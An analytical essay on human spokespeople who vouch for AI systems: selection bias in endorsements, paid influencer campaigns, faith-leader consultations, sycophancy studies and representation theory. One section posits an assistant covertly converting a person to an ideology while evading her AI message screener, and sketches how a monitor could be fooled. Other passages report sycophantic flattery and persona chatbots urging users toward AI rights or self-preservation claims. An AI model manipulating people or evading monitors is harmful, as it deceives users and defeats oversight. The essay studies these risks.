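Suppose a company claims that its AI system gives safe advice about medicines. A patient has no idea whether this is true, so she gives it a probability of 0.5. An independent doctor examines the system. Assume that the doctor endorses the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The endorsement is then four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. Among 200 claims like this one, half of them true, the doctor would endorse 80 true claims and 20 false ones, so the patient should raise her probability to 0.8 when she hears the endorsement.

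Now suppose the company asks ten such doctors, who judge independently, and publicises one who says yes. It will find one unless all ten say no. The chance of that is about one in ten million if the claim is true (0.2¹⁰) and about 11% if it is false (0.8¹⁰). The likelihood ratio becomes (1 − 0.2¹⁰)/(1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 1.12, and the patient should give the claim a probability of only about 0.53. The table gives the same calculation for smaller numbers of doctors.

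| Doctors asked | Chance of at least one endorsement if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 2.67 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 2.03 | 0.67 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 0.60 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.53 |

The doctor in the company's advertisement has done nothing wrong. She examined the system as carefully as she would have if nobody else had looked at it, and she gave her honest opinion. The company deceives patients by hiding the refusals. If the claim is false, about eight of the ten doctors will have refused to endorse it. Each endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four, and each refusal divides them by four. A patient who hears only one endorsement, and doesn't know about the other doctors, puts the probability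 of the claim at 4 in 5. The same patient would put it at about 1 in 4,000 after hearing about two endorsements and eight refusals.

A company could also try to change the doctor's opinion. Suppose it asks only one doctor, but its system talks to her first and has a 50% chance of persuading her if she would otherwise have refused, whether or not the claim is true. The chance of an endorsement rises from 0.8 to 0.9 if the claim is true and from 0.2 to 0.6 if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, and the probability that an endorsed claim is true falls to 0.6. A patient who does not know about the conversation still puts that probability at 0.8. The difference between the patient's estimate and the correct figure measures the deception. It is 0.20 here and was about 0.27 when the company chose from ten doctors.

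Talking to the system can also improve the doctor's judgement. If the conversation corrected her mistakes, so that she endorsed true claims with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.1, the ratio would rise to 9 and her endorsement would be stronger evidence than before. This depends on whether the system's arguments persuade her more often when the claim is true. The patient can't tell whether they do, because the doctor's endorsement sounds the same either way.

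A fee that persuades half of the doctors who would have refused has the same effect as the system's conversation, and a fee that persuades all of them makes the endorsement worthless. Real doctors are also less independent than these ten. They share training and read the same journals, so if one refuses, the others probably will too. This makes it harder for a company to find a lone doctor willing to endorse, so selection does less damage than the table suggests.

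### Paying online creators

Shibu (2026), in *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000*, relays a CNBC report that the two companies were paying some creators $400,000 to $600,000 each to promote their AI tools over several months. Many AI brands paid up to $100,000 per post for shorter campaigns. Lia Haberman, a creator-business specialist quoted in Fortune (2026), says people began trusting individuals more than institutions about 20 years ago. Her view is consistent with Edelman's finding that Americans trust people like themselves far more than chief executives.

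Viewers can partly check some of this promotion. A creator who films herself fixing a program with a coding assistant shows that it worked at least once, although she may have cut the attempts that failed. Other creators refuse the work. Jack Lepiarz, who has more than 7 million followers, turned down $20,000 to promote image generators because he thought AI would make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living. Viewers who see only the creators who accepted will not know how many refused.

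Other campaigns have promoted the industry's political aims, which viewers are less able to check. Build American AI is a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections). The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* summarizes, in Russian, a Wired investigation into the nonprofit's two-stage campaign. Lifestyle influencers first promoted American innovation, and marketing agencies then offered creators $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's technological progress as a threat to Americans. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* lists jobs, data privacy and national security among the suggested themes.

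The suggested script had the creator say she had just found out how hard China was trying to overtake the United States in AI, and that China might get hold of her children's data. Concern about China's progress may be reasonable, but the creator, an animator, had not found this out herself. She was reading someone else's words, which made her sound like a worried parent sharing her own discovery.

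Disclosure can also leave out the most useful fact, which is who paid. One Instagram post from the first stage, by an influencer with 1.4 million followers, carried an advertising label that did not name the client. The Insider found that someone later edited the post to add a line about a partnership with Build American AI. Until then, viewers knew the post was paid for, but not that the money came from a group promoting the AI industry.

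OpenAI told Wired that it had no corporate ties to Build American AI or Leading the Future and had given them no funding or other support. Palantir also denied funding them. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that Leading the Future had raised at least $50 million from donors including the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. OpenAI's denial can still be accurate, because Brockman can give his own money. But someone deciding how far to trust a video about AI policy would probably want to know about his donation as well as OpenAI's denial.

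Build American AI also advertised a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000, or roughly a dollar a name, on advertisements asking people to help the US industry "beat China" by giving their contact details. The people who signed up may well have agreed with the message, but the length of the list also depends on the advertising budget. A group on the other side of the debate, Public First Action, described its work as a fight against "Big Tech", though its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, a large AI company.

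### Hidden payments

US disclosure rules for online creators are weaker for political payments than for commercial ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), first published in The New York Times, reports that the Federal Trade Commission requires creators to disclose paid commercial content but exempts political messaging. Only four states require disclosure of paid political posts, and their rules do not cover federal elections. The article is about candidates, not AI, but the same exemption may allow a creator to be paid to argue against regulating chatbots without disclosing it, even though a creator paid to praise a chatbot must disclose the payment.

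The largest investigation of undisclosed promotion about AI is Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026. It identified more than 80 influencers on X who, over more than a year, had "likely" been paid to link to articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. At least two dozen campaigns appeared to run through Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company. Many of the articles defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China or attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", while three took a cautious view of AI. Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor, although one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

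Model Republic inferred the payments from the links. A creator's shortened link usually passed through a tracking address with a code for the creator and the campaign. Many of the links led to pages whose addresses listed Urban Legend as the source of the visit. In its terms for creators, which appeared in web code from December 2023, Urban Legend promised fees for "Conversions", such as clicks and sign-ups. Under those terms, a creator earns more when more followers act, whether or not the article is accurate.

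This is strong evidence that Urban Legend was involved and reasonable evidence that creators earned money from the links. It is weak evidence about who commissioned the campaigns, since Nvidia could benefit from a campaign it didn't pay for. In *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, Radauskas (2026) describes the influencers' role in boosting the sales as alleged. Urban Legend declined to comment.

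Somebody may have paid for the articles as well as the posts. Trending Politics had filed four of its five articles in these campaigns as sponsored. Upward News, which sells advertisements written as editorials, ran an unsigned article praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to the article within two and a half hours. A reader who followed an influencer to that article would think that two sources agreed. If each were as reliable as the independent doctor, their combined likelihood ratio would be 4 × 4 = 16, and the reader should give the claim a probability of 0.94. But if one client had paid for both the post and the article, and the influencer and Upward News would each have taken the money whatever the claim, their agreement would not be evidence for it.

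Paid creators often say that the money did not change their views. Josh Greene, a progressive influencer whom Tom Steyer paid $21,500 during his campaign for governor of California, told The New York Times that he takes money only from candidates he would support anyway. Even if that is true, Greene's followers could overestimate how much his support proved, because a well-funded campaign can find sincere supporters and make them much more visible than sincere critics.

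Campaigns can also invent a creator's connection to the audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a creator living in Missouri who complained on camera about the cost of living "here in Michigan" and urged people to vote for a Senate candidate there. A neighbour's view carries weight because she lives with the same prices and politicians, but this creator's audience gave that weight to someone who lived in another state.

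These campaigns show that the industry and its allies can buy human credibility on a large scale, but they don't show how many viewers changed their minds. None of the campaigns used a person to deliver an AI system's own advice.

### Consulting religious leaders and borrowing their credibility

AI companies also sought out religious leaders in 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice* describes the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, where representatives of the two companies met faith leaders in New York. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organised the meeting. The Lion's *The dangers are not innate to AI itself* dates it to 30 April and reports a plan for seven roundtables, leading to an ethical commitment for AI companies to sign in 2027. Neither article reports any payment.

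The companies say they want advice. PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) reports that executives acknowledged that moral questions about AI "can't be answered in labs alone". Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended an event with Pope Leo and spoke of working with "those who can see what we, from inside, cannot."

Critics quoted by The Decoder were less convinced. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, called the talks "at best a distraction" from questions of regulation and power. Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, saw "some aspect of PR" in them.

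Both sides could be right, because one meeting can serve as both consultation and publicity. In a consultation, religious leaders tell a company something that may change what it does. The company borrows their credibility when it uses their involvement to improve the public's opinion of its system. Suppose a rabbi advises a developer on how its chatbot should talk to people in mourning, and the developer rewrites the chatbot's instructions. The developer has consulted her even if the public never hears of it. If it then advertises the chatbot as "developed with faith leaders", customers may think she approved all of it, when she saw only the part about mourning and may dislike the rest.

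A company could show that it was consulting its advisers by publishing their advice, saying what it changed in response and which advice it rejected, and leaving them free to criticise it. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by involving faith leaders in Claude's constitution, a document about how its chatbot should behave, which their advice could affect. But readers can't tell from the leaders' participation which passages they changed or whether they approve of the result.

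Pope Leo has remained free to disagree. He writes in his letter on AI that such systems do not "have a moral conscience", which a company would not have a celebrity endorser say. Olah may still have gained some credibility by appearing at the event, but anyone who reads the letter can see that the Pope was not vouching for Claude.

Selection is a problem in consultation too. Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) reports an anthropologist's warning that this approach can favour some traditions and distort others. A company hears most from religious leaders who are willing to meet it. If it then reports that faith leaders support its approach, it is presenting a selective sample, even if unintentionally, like the company that publicises one doctor in ten.

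### Spokespeople whom the system has persuaded

A spokesperson the AI system has persuaded is harder to detect than a paid one, because she believes what she says and there is no payment to find. She also does not need an official role. In 2022, for example, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly argued that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient, although Google rejected the claim.

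Ordinary use of an AI system can weaken an intermediary's judgement without anybody intending it. For example, the health workers in Rajasthan checked their chatbot's answers less as they came to trust it. In terms of the calculation, a health worker who stops checking is almost as likely to pass on a false answer as a true one, and her neighbours will not know that she has stopped.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay Adele Lopez posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, describes users, mainly of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose chatbots had adopted personas that claimed to be conscious. Some of these users posted the personas' manifestos, started online communities, campaigned for AI rights and shared prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. They started by passing on what their chatbots wrote and came to vouch for the chatbots' claims.

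Lopez's account shows that people do this, but not how common it is. She looked for striking public posts, so she could not count the users who met such a persona and ignored it. The chatbots wrote much of the material, which makes it hard to tell a convinced believer from someone playing a game. Users who already believed in machine consciousness may have prompted the chatbot to agree with them. The posts also record attempts to spread the personas, but a prompt on a forum does not prove that anyone used it or that it changed anyone's beliefs.

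There is better evidence on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users and flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The models were also given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

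In one experiment, 800 people each spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A second experiment, in which 804 people read about invented conflicts, found larger effects on how right people thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

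One version supported participants and the other was more critical, so the experiments can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. They also measured only what people said they would do, and did not test whether the chatbot could cause delusions. Cheng and colleagues mention media reports of chatbots reinforcing delusional thinking, but describe these as isolated.

Sycophancy mostly strengthens views that people already hold, so it could turn someone who is already leaning that way into a spokesperson for the system, though it won't do this to every user. For example, a pastor who thinks a chatbot might benefit his congregation could ask the chatbot whether to recommend it. If it praises his care for his congregation and supports the plan, he may go ahead with more confidence but no more information, and sincerely tell them that he has thought hard about it.

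An AI system could become good at winning over potential spokespeople without anyone planning it. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers train models partly on users' feedback, and that users rate flattering answers more highly. A developer that followed those ratings could produce such a system while trying only to make users happy.

### Whether one convert could persuade others

People who discuss AI safety online have considered a deliberate version of this problem. Suppose a man tells his AI assistant to write to an acquaintance in his name, for months if necessary, until she adopts an ideology and starts spreading it to her friends. He also tells the assistant to avoid anything that would alert the AI program that screens her messages. The exchange looks like an ordinary conversation about right and wrong. When she later talks to her friends, she speaks sincerely and in her own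 words, and they have no reason to be wary of her even if they are wary of strangers and machines.

The danger depends on how many people each convert persuades on average. If the average is 0.5, 1,000 initial converts will bring in 500 more, who will bring in 250, and so on to a total of 2,000. If the average is above one, the number of converts keeps growing until they run out of people who will listen. No study described here has measured this average for beliefs that began with an AI system.

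The woman's screening program could compare each message with what the man would normally write and flag anything out of character. But people change their minds, and if the program treated every change as a sign of manipulation, honest friends would be penalized for having new ideas. Those friends might start avoiding subjects that triggered a warning. Screening programs meant to protect free discussion would then influence which ideas people discussed.

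Screening messages for their likely effect may be better. If the man's assistant can predict that a message will push the woman towards the ideology, an equally capable program working for her should be able to predict it too. It could point out a false claim or explain why a conclusion doesn't follow. If the mistakes in several messages all pushed in the same direction, it would have good reason to suspect a campaign.

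This defence works less well if the woman's program is weaker than the man's assistant. It may also fail when no single message contains an obvious mistake. The assistant could draft 20 replies that an honest friend might have written and send only the most persuasive. The woman's program would receive that one reasonable message without the 19 discarded drafts, just as the patient sees only one of the ten doctors. The problem is worst on moral questions, where both programs may lack an agreed way to tell a good argument from one that only sounds good.

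The argument shows that such an attack is possible in principle, but it leaves out much of what happens in ordinary life. A convert's friends argue back, and some of them may change her mind again. Persuasion also fades, as Hackenburg and colleagues found when they recontacted participants months later. However, an assistant that wrote to someone every week could keep renewing its effect.

### What AI adds to an old practice

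Companies and politicians chose and paid spokespeople long before AI, and listeners know that a doctor in a toothpaste advertisement was paid. This is a good objection to treating the payments of 2026 as new. The creators who took money from AI companies did what other creators do for political candidates, and the calculation about ten doctors applies equally to toothpaste advertisements.

A persuasive AI system would make the practice cheaper and easier to scale. A lobbyist has to visit doctors one at a time, while a system can talk to thousands at once and adapt its argument to each of them. The company could then combine persuasion with selection. If it asked ten doctors and its system won over half of those who would have refused, it would find at least one endorser for a false claim about 99.99% of the time, so the endorsement would give patients almost no evidence that the claim was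 true.

Persuading many experts with the same system would also make their agreement weaker evidence. If three doctors independently endorse a claim, their endorsements have a combined likelihood ratio of 64, and a patient should give the claim a probability of more than 0.98. If all three accepted the same argument from the same model, their endorsements may be worth no more than one doctor's. Drug company representatives have long shown the same slides to many doctors, but those doctors could still ask a colleague who had not seen the slides. If most of a profession consulted the same few models, such colleagues would be harder to find.

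Outsiders would also be less likely to discover the influence. Journalists found the political payments in campaign finance reports, and Model Republic found tracking codes in links. A doctor's private conversation with an AI system may leave a record that only she and the company can read, and she may not remember that she changed her mind during it.

All of this assumes that AI systems can persuade experts of false claims in their own fields, which none of the experiments described so far has shown. Hackenburg and colleagues tested members of the public on policy questions, and Cheng and colleagues tested people on their personal conflicts. A doctor who knows the research on a drug should be harder to mislead about it than a member of the public, though she may be no harder to mislead about how reliable an AI system is. The 2026 cases also provide no evidence that a company has used a system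 to influence potential endorsers.

An experiment could measure the numbers assumed in the example. Doctors would judge a mixture of true and false claims about an AI system's performance, and some of the doctors would first talk to a model that argued for every claim. If those conversations raised endorsements of false claims from 20% to 60% and of true ones only from 80% to 90%, as in the example, patients deciding whether to trust a doctor's endorsement would have good reason to ask if she had talked to such a model.

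## Who has the authority to say what the system means?

An AI company can say with authority what it designed a system to do and which of the system's answers it will stand behind. Nobody has comparable authority to say what the system believes or wants, if it believes or wants anything. Spokespeople can move from one kind of claim to the other without noticing. When a hospital spokesperson says "Our system recommends a lower dose," they may be giving the hospital's advice or reporting what a program wrote. The sentence may also suggest that the program has considered the patient and formed a view.

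Sociologists and political theorists have long argued about what entitles one person to speak for others. Their work is useful here because some of it deals with spokespeople nobody chose and subjects that cannot talk.

### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

*Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) follows three marine researchers who came to speak for a population of scallops. By the early 1970s the scallops at Brest, in north-western France, had almost disappeared, and catches in nearby St Brieuc Bay were falling. The researchers had seen growers in Japan hang fine net bags in the sea. Scallop larvae attached themselves to material inside the bags and grew, safe from starfish, until they were large enough to sow on the sea bed. The researchers wanted to know whether the French species would attach itself, or "anchor", in the same way.

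The researchers tried different depths and materials, collected and counted about a hundred anchored larvae, and presented the results in tables and curves to other scientists at Brest in November 1974. Their colleagues agreed that the species anchors, on condition that the researchers acknowledged earlier work that had predicted it. The fishermen's elected delegates had agreed in advance to accept the specialists' conclusions. The three researchers could now say what the scallops did and what the fishermen wanted, although they had dealt with very few of either. "To speak for others is to first silence those in whose name we speak," Callon writes. He compares counting larvae to counting votes, because in both cases a few individuals stand for a silent mass.

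The arrangement then failed. In later years the nets came up empty, and the researchers blamed currents, water temperature and predators. The scallops from the first year were growing in a protected part of the bay until one Christmas Eve, when fishermen raided the area and took them despite their delegates' promises. Other scientists and the project's funders began to have doubts.

An outside evaluator, who tests an AI system without building or selling it, can, like these researchers, speak for the system only as long as its behaviour matches what she says about it. Suppose she asks a system 100 medical questions and gets no dangerous answers. If the questions are a random sample of what patients ask, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the system's answers are dangerous, because a system with a 3% rate would pass all 100 only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). But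 a 3% rate would still mean 30,000 dangerous answers in a million. Her estimate also holds only for the version and the kinds of question she tested, so she has to keep testing.

Callon deliberately uses the same words for scallops and people, and describes both as betraying their spokespeople. This explains well how spokespeople lose their authority, but it hides a difference. The fishermen had reasons for the raid and could have explained them, while larvae that fail to attach are presumably not refusing anything. A spokesperson who misrepresents fishermen may also wrong them. Some spokespeople disagree about whether an AI system is more like the larvae or the fishermen, and Callon's method can't settle that. It does suggest asking both sides what the system would have to do to prove them wrong.

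### Authorisation and accountability

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) sets a stricter test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that Pitkin distinguished four views of representation: formalistic, descriptive, symbolic and substantive. The formalistic view concerns how a representative gets the position (authorisation) and how she answers for what she does with it (accountability). On the substantive view, a representative acts in the interests of the people she represents and responds to them. According to the same entry, she must protect their ability to authorise her and hold her to account, but she must also be free to act independently of their wishes.

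A nurse who explains an AI system's advice can be an authorized representative of the hospital, which gave her the job and can take it away, but not of the system. A chatbot might write "You may speak for me", but it might write the opposite if she worded the request differently. It also can't monitor what she later tells patients or dismiss her.

Someone can sometimes represent a party that has not authorised them. A baby cannot appoint a guardian, so a court appoints one and can remove a bad one. A court or regulator could in principle do the same for an AI system. But a guardian knows that a baby needs food and warmth, whereas nobody knows whether a language model needs anything. Pitkin's theory offers little help because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she never adequately explained how to identify the interests of the people being represented.

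### Claims that an audience can reject

Saward (2006) argues in *The Representative Claim* that Pitkin took the represented too much for granted. A politician who speaks for a town also portrays it, for instance as a town of worried parents or struggling shopkeepers, and presents herself as the right person to help them. Saward therefore treats representation as a claim that people may accept or reject, and divides the claim into five parts. The maker puts forward a subject, who stands for an object. The object is a portrayal of the represented, the referent is what is actually being portrayed, and the audience is whoever the claim is addressed to. The table applies this scheme to a member of parliament and to the 2022 dispute between Blake Lemoine and Google over whether the language model LaMDA was sentient.

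| | Member of parliament | Lemoine | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | The member | Lemoine | Google |
| Subject | The member, as the best person to serve the constituency | Lemoine, as someone who understands LaMDA | Google, as the company that built LaMDA |
| Object | The constituency's interests as the member describes them | LaMDA as a sentient being | LaMDA as a program that is not sentient |
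| Referent | The people who live there | The program | The program |
| Audience | Those same people | The public | The public |

The last two rows show what is unusual about speaking for an AI system. A politician's audience includes the people she describes, and they can tell her she is wrong. Saward calls this "reading back". In his example, Michael Howard led Britain's Conservatives into the 2005 election portraying voters as deeply concerned about immigration, and many voters did not accept the portrayal. LaMDA could not read anything back. It could have produced a sentence that contradicted Lemoine or Google, but whoever wrote the prompt would have had a large part in it. Only the public could reject the two claims, and it knew far less about the program than Lemoine or Google did.

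*Making representations*, a response to Saward, questions whether his scheme needs a referent, arguing that people can offer rival interpretations of the same object without appealing to anything beyond representation. This may be right about a town's interests, which people partly work out by arguing about them, but it is less convincing for an AI system's error rate. Even if a company describes its system as safe and every customer agrees, the system may give dangerous advice to one patient in fifty, and somebody can count those patients.

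In an article for openDemocracy, Saward recommends asking what the people subject to a claim think of it and whether they can make counter-claims. With AI systems, these questions are most useful when the claim is about people. A developer who announces that patients want quick answers from a chatbot is speaking for patients, who can disagree if asked.

### Speaking for those who cannot easily answer

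In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asked whether academics may ever speak for people who are unlike them or less privileged. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Privilege and Speaking for Others* (2014), she argued that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and whether they are true, so speakers cannot treat their position as irrelevant. She also argued that privileged people have, in many cases, worsened the oppression of the less privileged people they spoke for.

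Alcoff accepts that privileged people may sometimes speak for others, because some people are in no position to speak for themselves and a person may stay silent mainly to avoid criticism. Speaking *about* others instead of *for* them raises the same problem, since both involve telling an audience who those others are and what they need. She asks would-be speakers to examine why they want to speak, consider how their own position affects what they say, remain accountable for it, and look at its likely effects.

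These guidelines apply awkwardly to AI systems, because they were written for human groups whose members can suffer from being misrepresented. The advice about the speaker's position still applies. A company that denies its chatbot has feelings avoids questions about how it treats the chatbot, while a company that hints at feelings may attract customers who want a companion. Listeners should know about either interest. The advice about effects is also useful, because people can follow it without settling whether the system has a mind. Telling a lonely man that his chatbot would miss him could keep him from seeing his friends, even if the claim were true.

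MIT OpenCourseWare ends with the question of whether the guidelines solve the problem. They would not have settled the argument about LaMDA, because a speaker can examine his motives honestly, accept the consequences of speaking out, and still be wrong about the program he speaks for.

### Why "the system's view" is hard to pin down

A spokesperson who reports what an AI system "thinks" has usually seen only one answer or a few. A language model writes by calculating how probable each possible next word (or part of a word) is. The software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Picking words this way is called sampling, and it means the same question can produce different advice.

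Suppose a model answers a question about a patient's blood-pressure tablets with "halve the dose" in 70% of runs and "keep the dose" in the other 30%. Two nurses who each ask once may honestly report opposite recommendations. If one nurse asks three times, all three answers will agree only 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37). Saying "the system recommends halving the dose" would accurately report one run but describe the system poorly, because it leaves out the answer given in 30% of runs.

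Developers can reduce the randomness, but the answer can still vary with the wording of the question and the version of the model. It may also depend on what came earlier in the conversation and on instructions from the developer or the hospital that the nurse never sees. If the hospital has told the system never to suggest reducing a medicine, the lack of such a suggestion is no evidence either way about whether a lower dose would be better.

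A developer may hide an answer that its model would otherwise have given, and may also fail to stop one that it dislikes. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) gives an example of each. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had instructions to avoid discussing Tiananmen. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, repeatedly described Israel's intervention in Gaza as a "genocide", against Musk's specific instructions. Musk could state his company's position on Gaza, but he could not truthfully have said that Grok's answers expressed it.

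Cuffari and colleagues go further and argue that language models have no point of view. They work in the enactive tradition of cognitive science, which ties agency to how living things keep themselves going. A language model depends on people to run and maintain it. It is trained to reduce a measure of error that people chose, so on this theory it has no standards of its own. Its text reads as if someone intended it because the model learned from text written by people with intentions.

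Philosophers who think a mind needs only the right kind of information processing will reject this argument. But even if Cuffari and colleagues are right, a system without a point of view can behave consistently, and a spokesperson can describe that behavior. She might say, "With our hospital's instructions, this version suggested a lower dose in 68 of 100 runs, using ten different wordings." Patients won't want to hear that at the bedside, but someone at the hospital should be able to find it out before a nurse tells patients what the system recommends.

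It is also somewhat unclear what the spokesperson is describing. "The system" may refer to the underlying model, the product that a company builds around it, or a character that emerged in one long conversation. Thousands of people can talk to the same model at once and meet characters with very different opinions. According to *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, the idea that a people exists only in being represented by its sovereign goes back to Thomas Hobbes. A chatbot's personality may likewise exist only in a user's account of it, if the user picks the most striking passages from months of conversation and presents them as one individual with settled wishes.

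In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that describing AI in human terms made no substantial difference to participants' opinions. They were testing critics' worry that words such as "thinks" and "decides" are enough to mislead the public. Most of the 815 US participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in a version that used human terms or one that avoided them. Participants answered questions before and after reading, such as whether the user, the developer or deployer, or the AI itself was most responsible for a harm. A separate group read articles about the dangers of AI, and their opinions did shift, so the experiment could detect a change.

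A spokesperson who says "the system thinks" in passing is therefore unlikely to change many minds immediately. But Hou and colleagues note that repeated exposure could have a larger effect. Their texts were also neutral explanations of a technology, which is very different from hearing a trusted person say that a particular chatbot is afraid of being switched off.

### Asking the model

Letting the model speak for itself does not settle the question, because its description of itself is one more answer and varies for the same reasons as the others. Language models learn from a great deal of writing in which people describe their feelings, so a model can produce a convincing account of fear without being afraid. A developer can also train a model to deny that it is conscious. If a model would write "I am sentient" just as readily whether or not it was, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the statement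 is no evidence either way. The same is true of a denial that the developer trained into it.

Some self-descriptions are easier to check. Suppose a model explains that it recommended a lower dose because of a patient's kidney test. A researcher can change the test result to normal, keep everything else the same, and rerun the question many times. If the model recommends the lower dose just as often, the kidney test probably wasn't the reason. A nurse who had passed on the explanation would then probably have given the patient a false reason for the advice, even if the advice was good.

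Researchers can also test whether a model detects changes to its own internal workings. They alter something inside it, ask whether it notices anything unusual, and compare its answers with those from unaltered runs. Without the unaltered runs, a model that always reported something unusual would get a perfect score. If a model reported a change in 60 of 100 altered runs and 10 of 100 unaltered ones, a report would be six times as likely after a change as without one (a likelihood ratio of 6), which would make it useful evidence of that kind of change.

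A model's ability to detect changes to itself would not show that it was right about its feelings. Researchers know when they have altered a model, so they can check its answers, but they have no independent record of whether it is afraid. A model that detects alterations well might deserve somewhat more attention when it describes its feelings, but its developer could still have trained it to give a particular answer.

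### What each claimant is in a position to know

The developer usually knows the most about a system. It has records of how it trained the model, and it can compare versions and run tests that outsiders cannot. It also has the most to gain from a flattering account, as Remington Rand did with UNIVAC. When Google rejected Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient, it had far better access to the program than the public did, but it was also defending its own product. Google's technical knowledge was a good reason to take its answer seriously, but owning LaMDA did not make that answer more likely to be right.

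A deployer such as a hospital knows less about the model than its developer does, but more about how its own staff use it. It can also adopt an answer as its own advice, a power that technical knowledge doesn't provide. Once a hospital tells patients to follow the system on tablet doses, they need to know what the hospital means rather than what the system "meant", and the hospital can tell them.

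An outside evaluator has less to gain than the developer from praising the system, so she can be more credible about how often it makes mistakes. But she usually depends on the developer for access. If the developer releases a different version from the one she tested, she can't speak for the system people are using.

Devoted users know a system in another way, through longer conversations than any evaluator would have the patience for. In 2025, when OpenAI moved to replace GPT-4o in ChatGPT, some users campaigned to keep the older model. They were the best authorities on what they would lose, and a company that ignored them would have overlooked a real loss. On Saward's scheme, they were making a claim about themselves that other users could accept or dispute.

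A user who said that GPT-4o itself wanted to survive was making a different claim on much weaker evidence. The chatbot had been answering someone who hoped it would stay, and a user who wanted it gone might have got an equally moving argument for retiring it. The same problem affects the GPT-4o users Adele Lopez described, who may have shaped the personas whose manifestos they published. Long acquaintance usually makes a witness more reliable, but long use of a system that adapts to its user may just bring what the witness observes closer to what he hopes for.

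The robot artist Ai-Da appeared before a House of Lords committee in 2022 with its maker and human spokesperson, Aidan Meller. The committee could learn from the robot's answers what such a machine was able to produce, but it needed Meller for anything else. He could explain who had built and programmed the robot and correct its wrong answers. Of the two, only he could refuse to stand behind something the other had said.

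### Human proxies in politics

Some politicians have offered to carry out an AI system's decisions. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, as the human proxy for a chatbot called VIC, and Steve Endacott stood for the British Parliament with an AI persona called AI Steve. Neither won. In 2025 the Japanese party Path to Rebirth decided to make an AI its leader, with a human assistant.

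If Miller had won, VIC, the chatbot he had promised to follow, could not have forced him to keep that promise. Voters could have punished him at the next election for breaking it. The company that supplied the underlying model could also have altered his decisions by changing or withdrawing the model, even though voters had not elected the company.

The proxy would have considerable power even if he kept his promise, because someone has to write the questions. Suppose a council must decide whether to close a swimming pool. "Should the city keep spending $2 million a year on a pool that few people use?" is likely to get a different answer from "Should the city close the only pool where local children can learn to swim?" A proxy who wrote the question, chose which documents to attach and could rerun the system until he liked the answer would be making the decision himself. He could then tell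 angry residents that he had only followed the system's recommendation.

This arrangement has two faults by Pitkin's test. Voters authorise Endacott, who then promises not to use the independent judgement that Pitkin thought a representative should keep. He also makes it harder for voters to hold him to account when he says that the machine made the decision. He could have avoided the second fault by treating the AI persona as an adviser and defending each vote as his own, but voters would then have been choosing him in much the same way as they choose any other candidate.

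A party leader is in a somewhat different position, because a party can decide how to choose and remove one. Members who disliked the AI leader's decisions could replace the system, the assistant or both. To know which was at fault, they would need to see the questions the assistant asked, any instructions he gave the system, and the answers he discarded.

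## Who answers when the message is wrong or does harm?

People may blame the person who delivers an AI system's message for an error she could not have prevented, or blame the system for a person's mistake. Courts can instead hold the organisation that deployed the system responsible. But a victim still has to show what went wrong, and in Britain's Post Office scandal, people who vouched for a computer system helped keep that evidence from victims for years.

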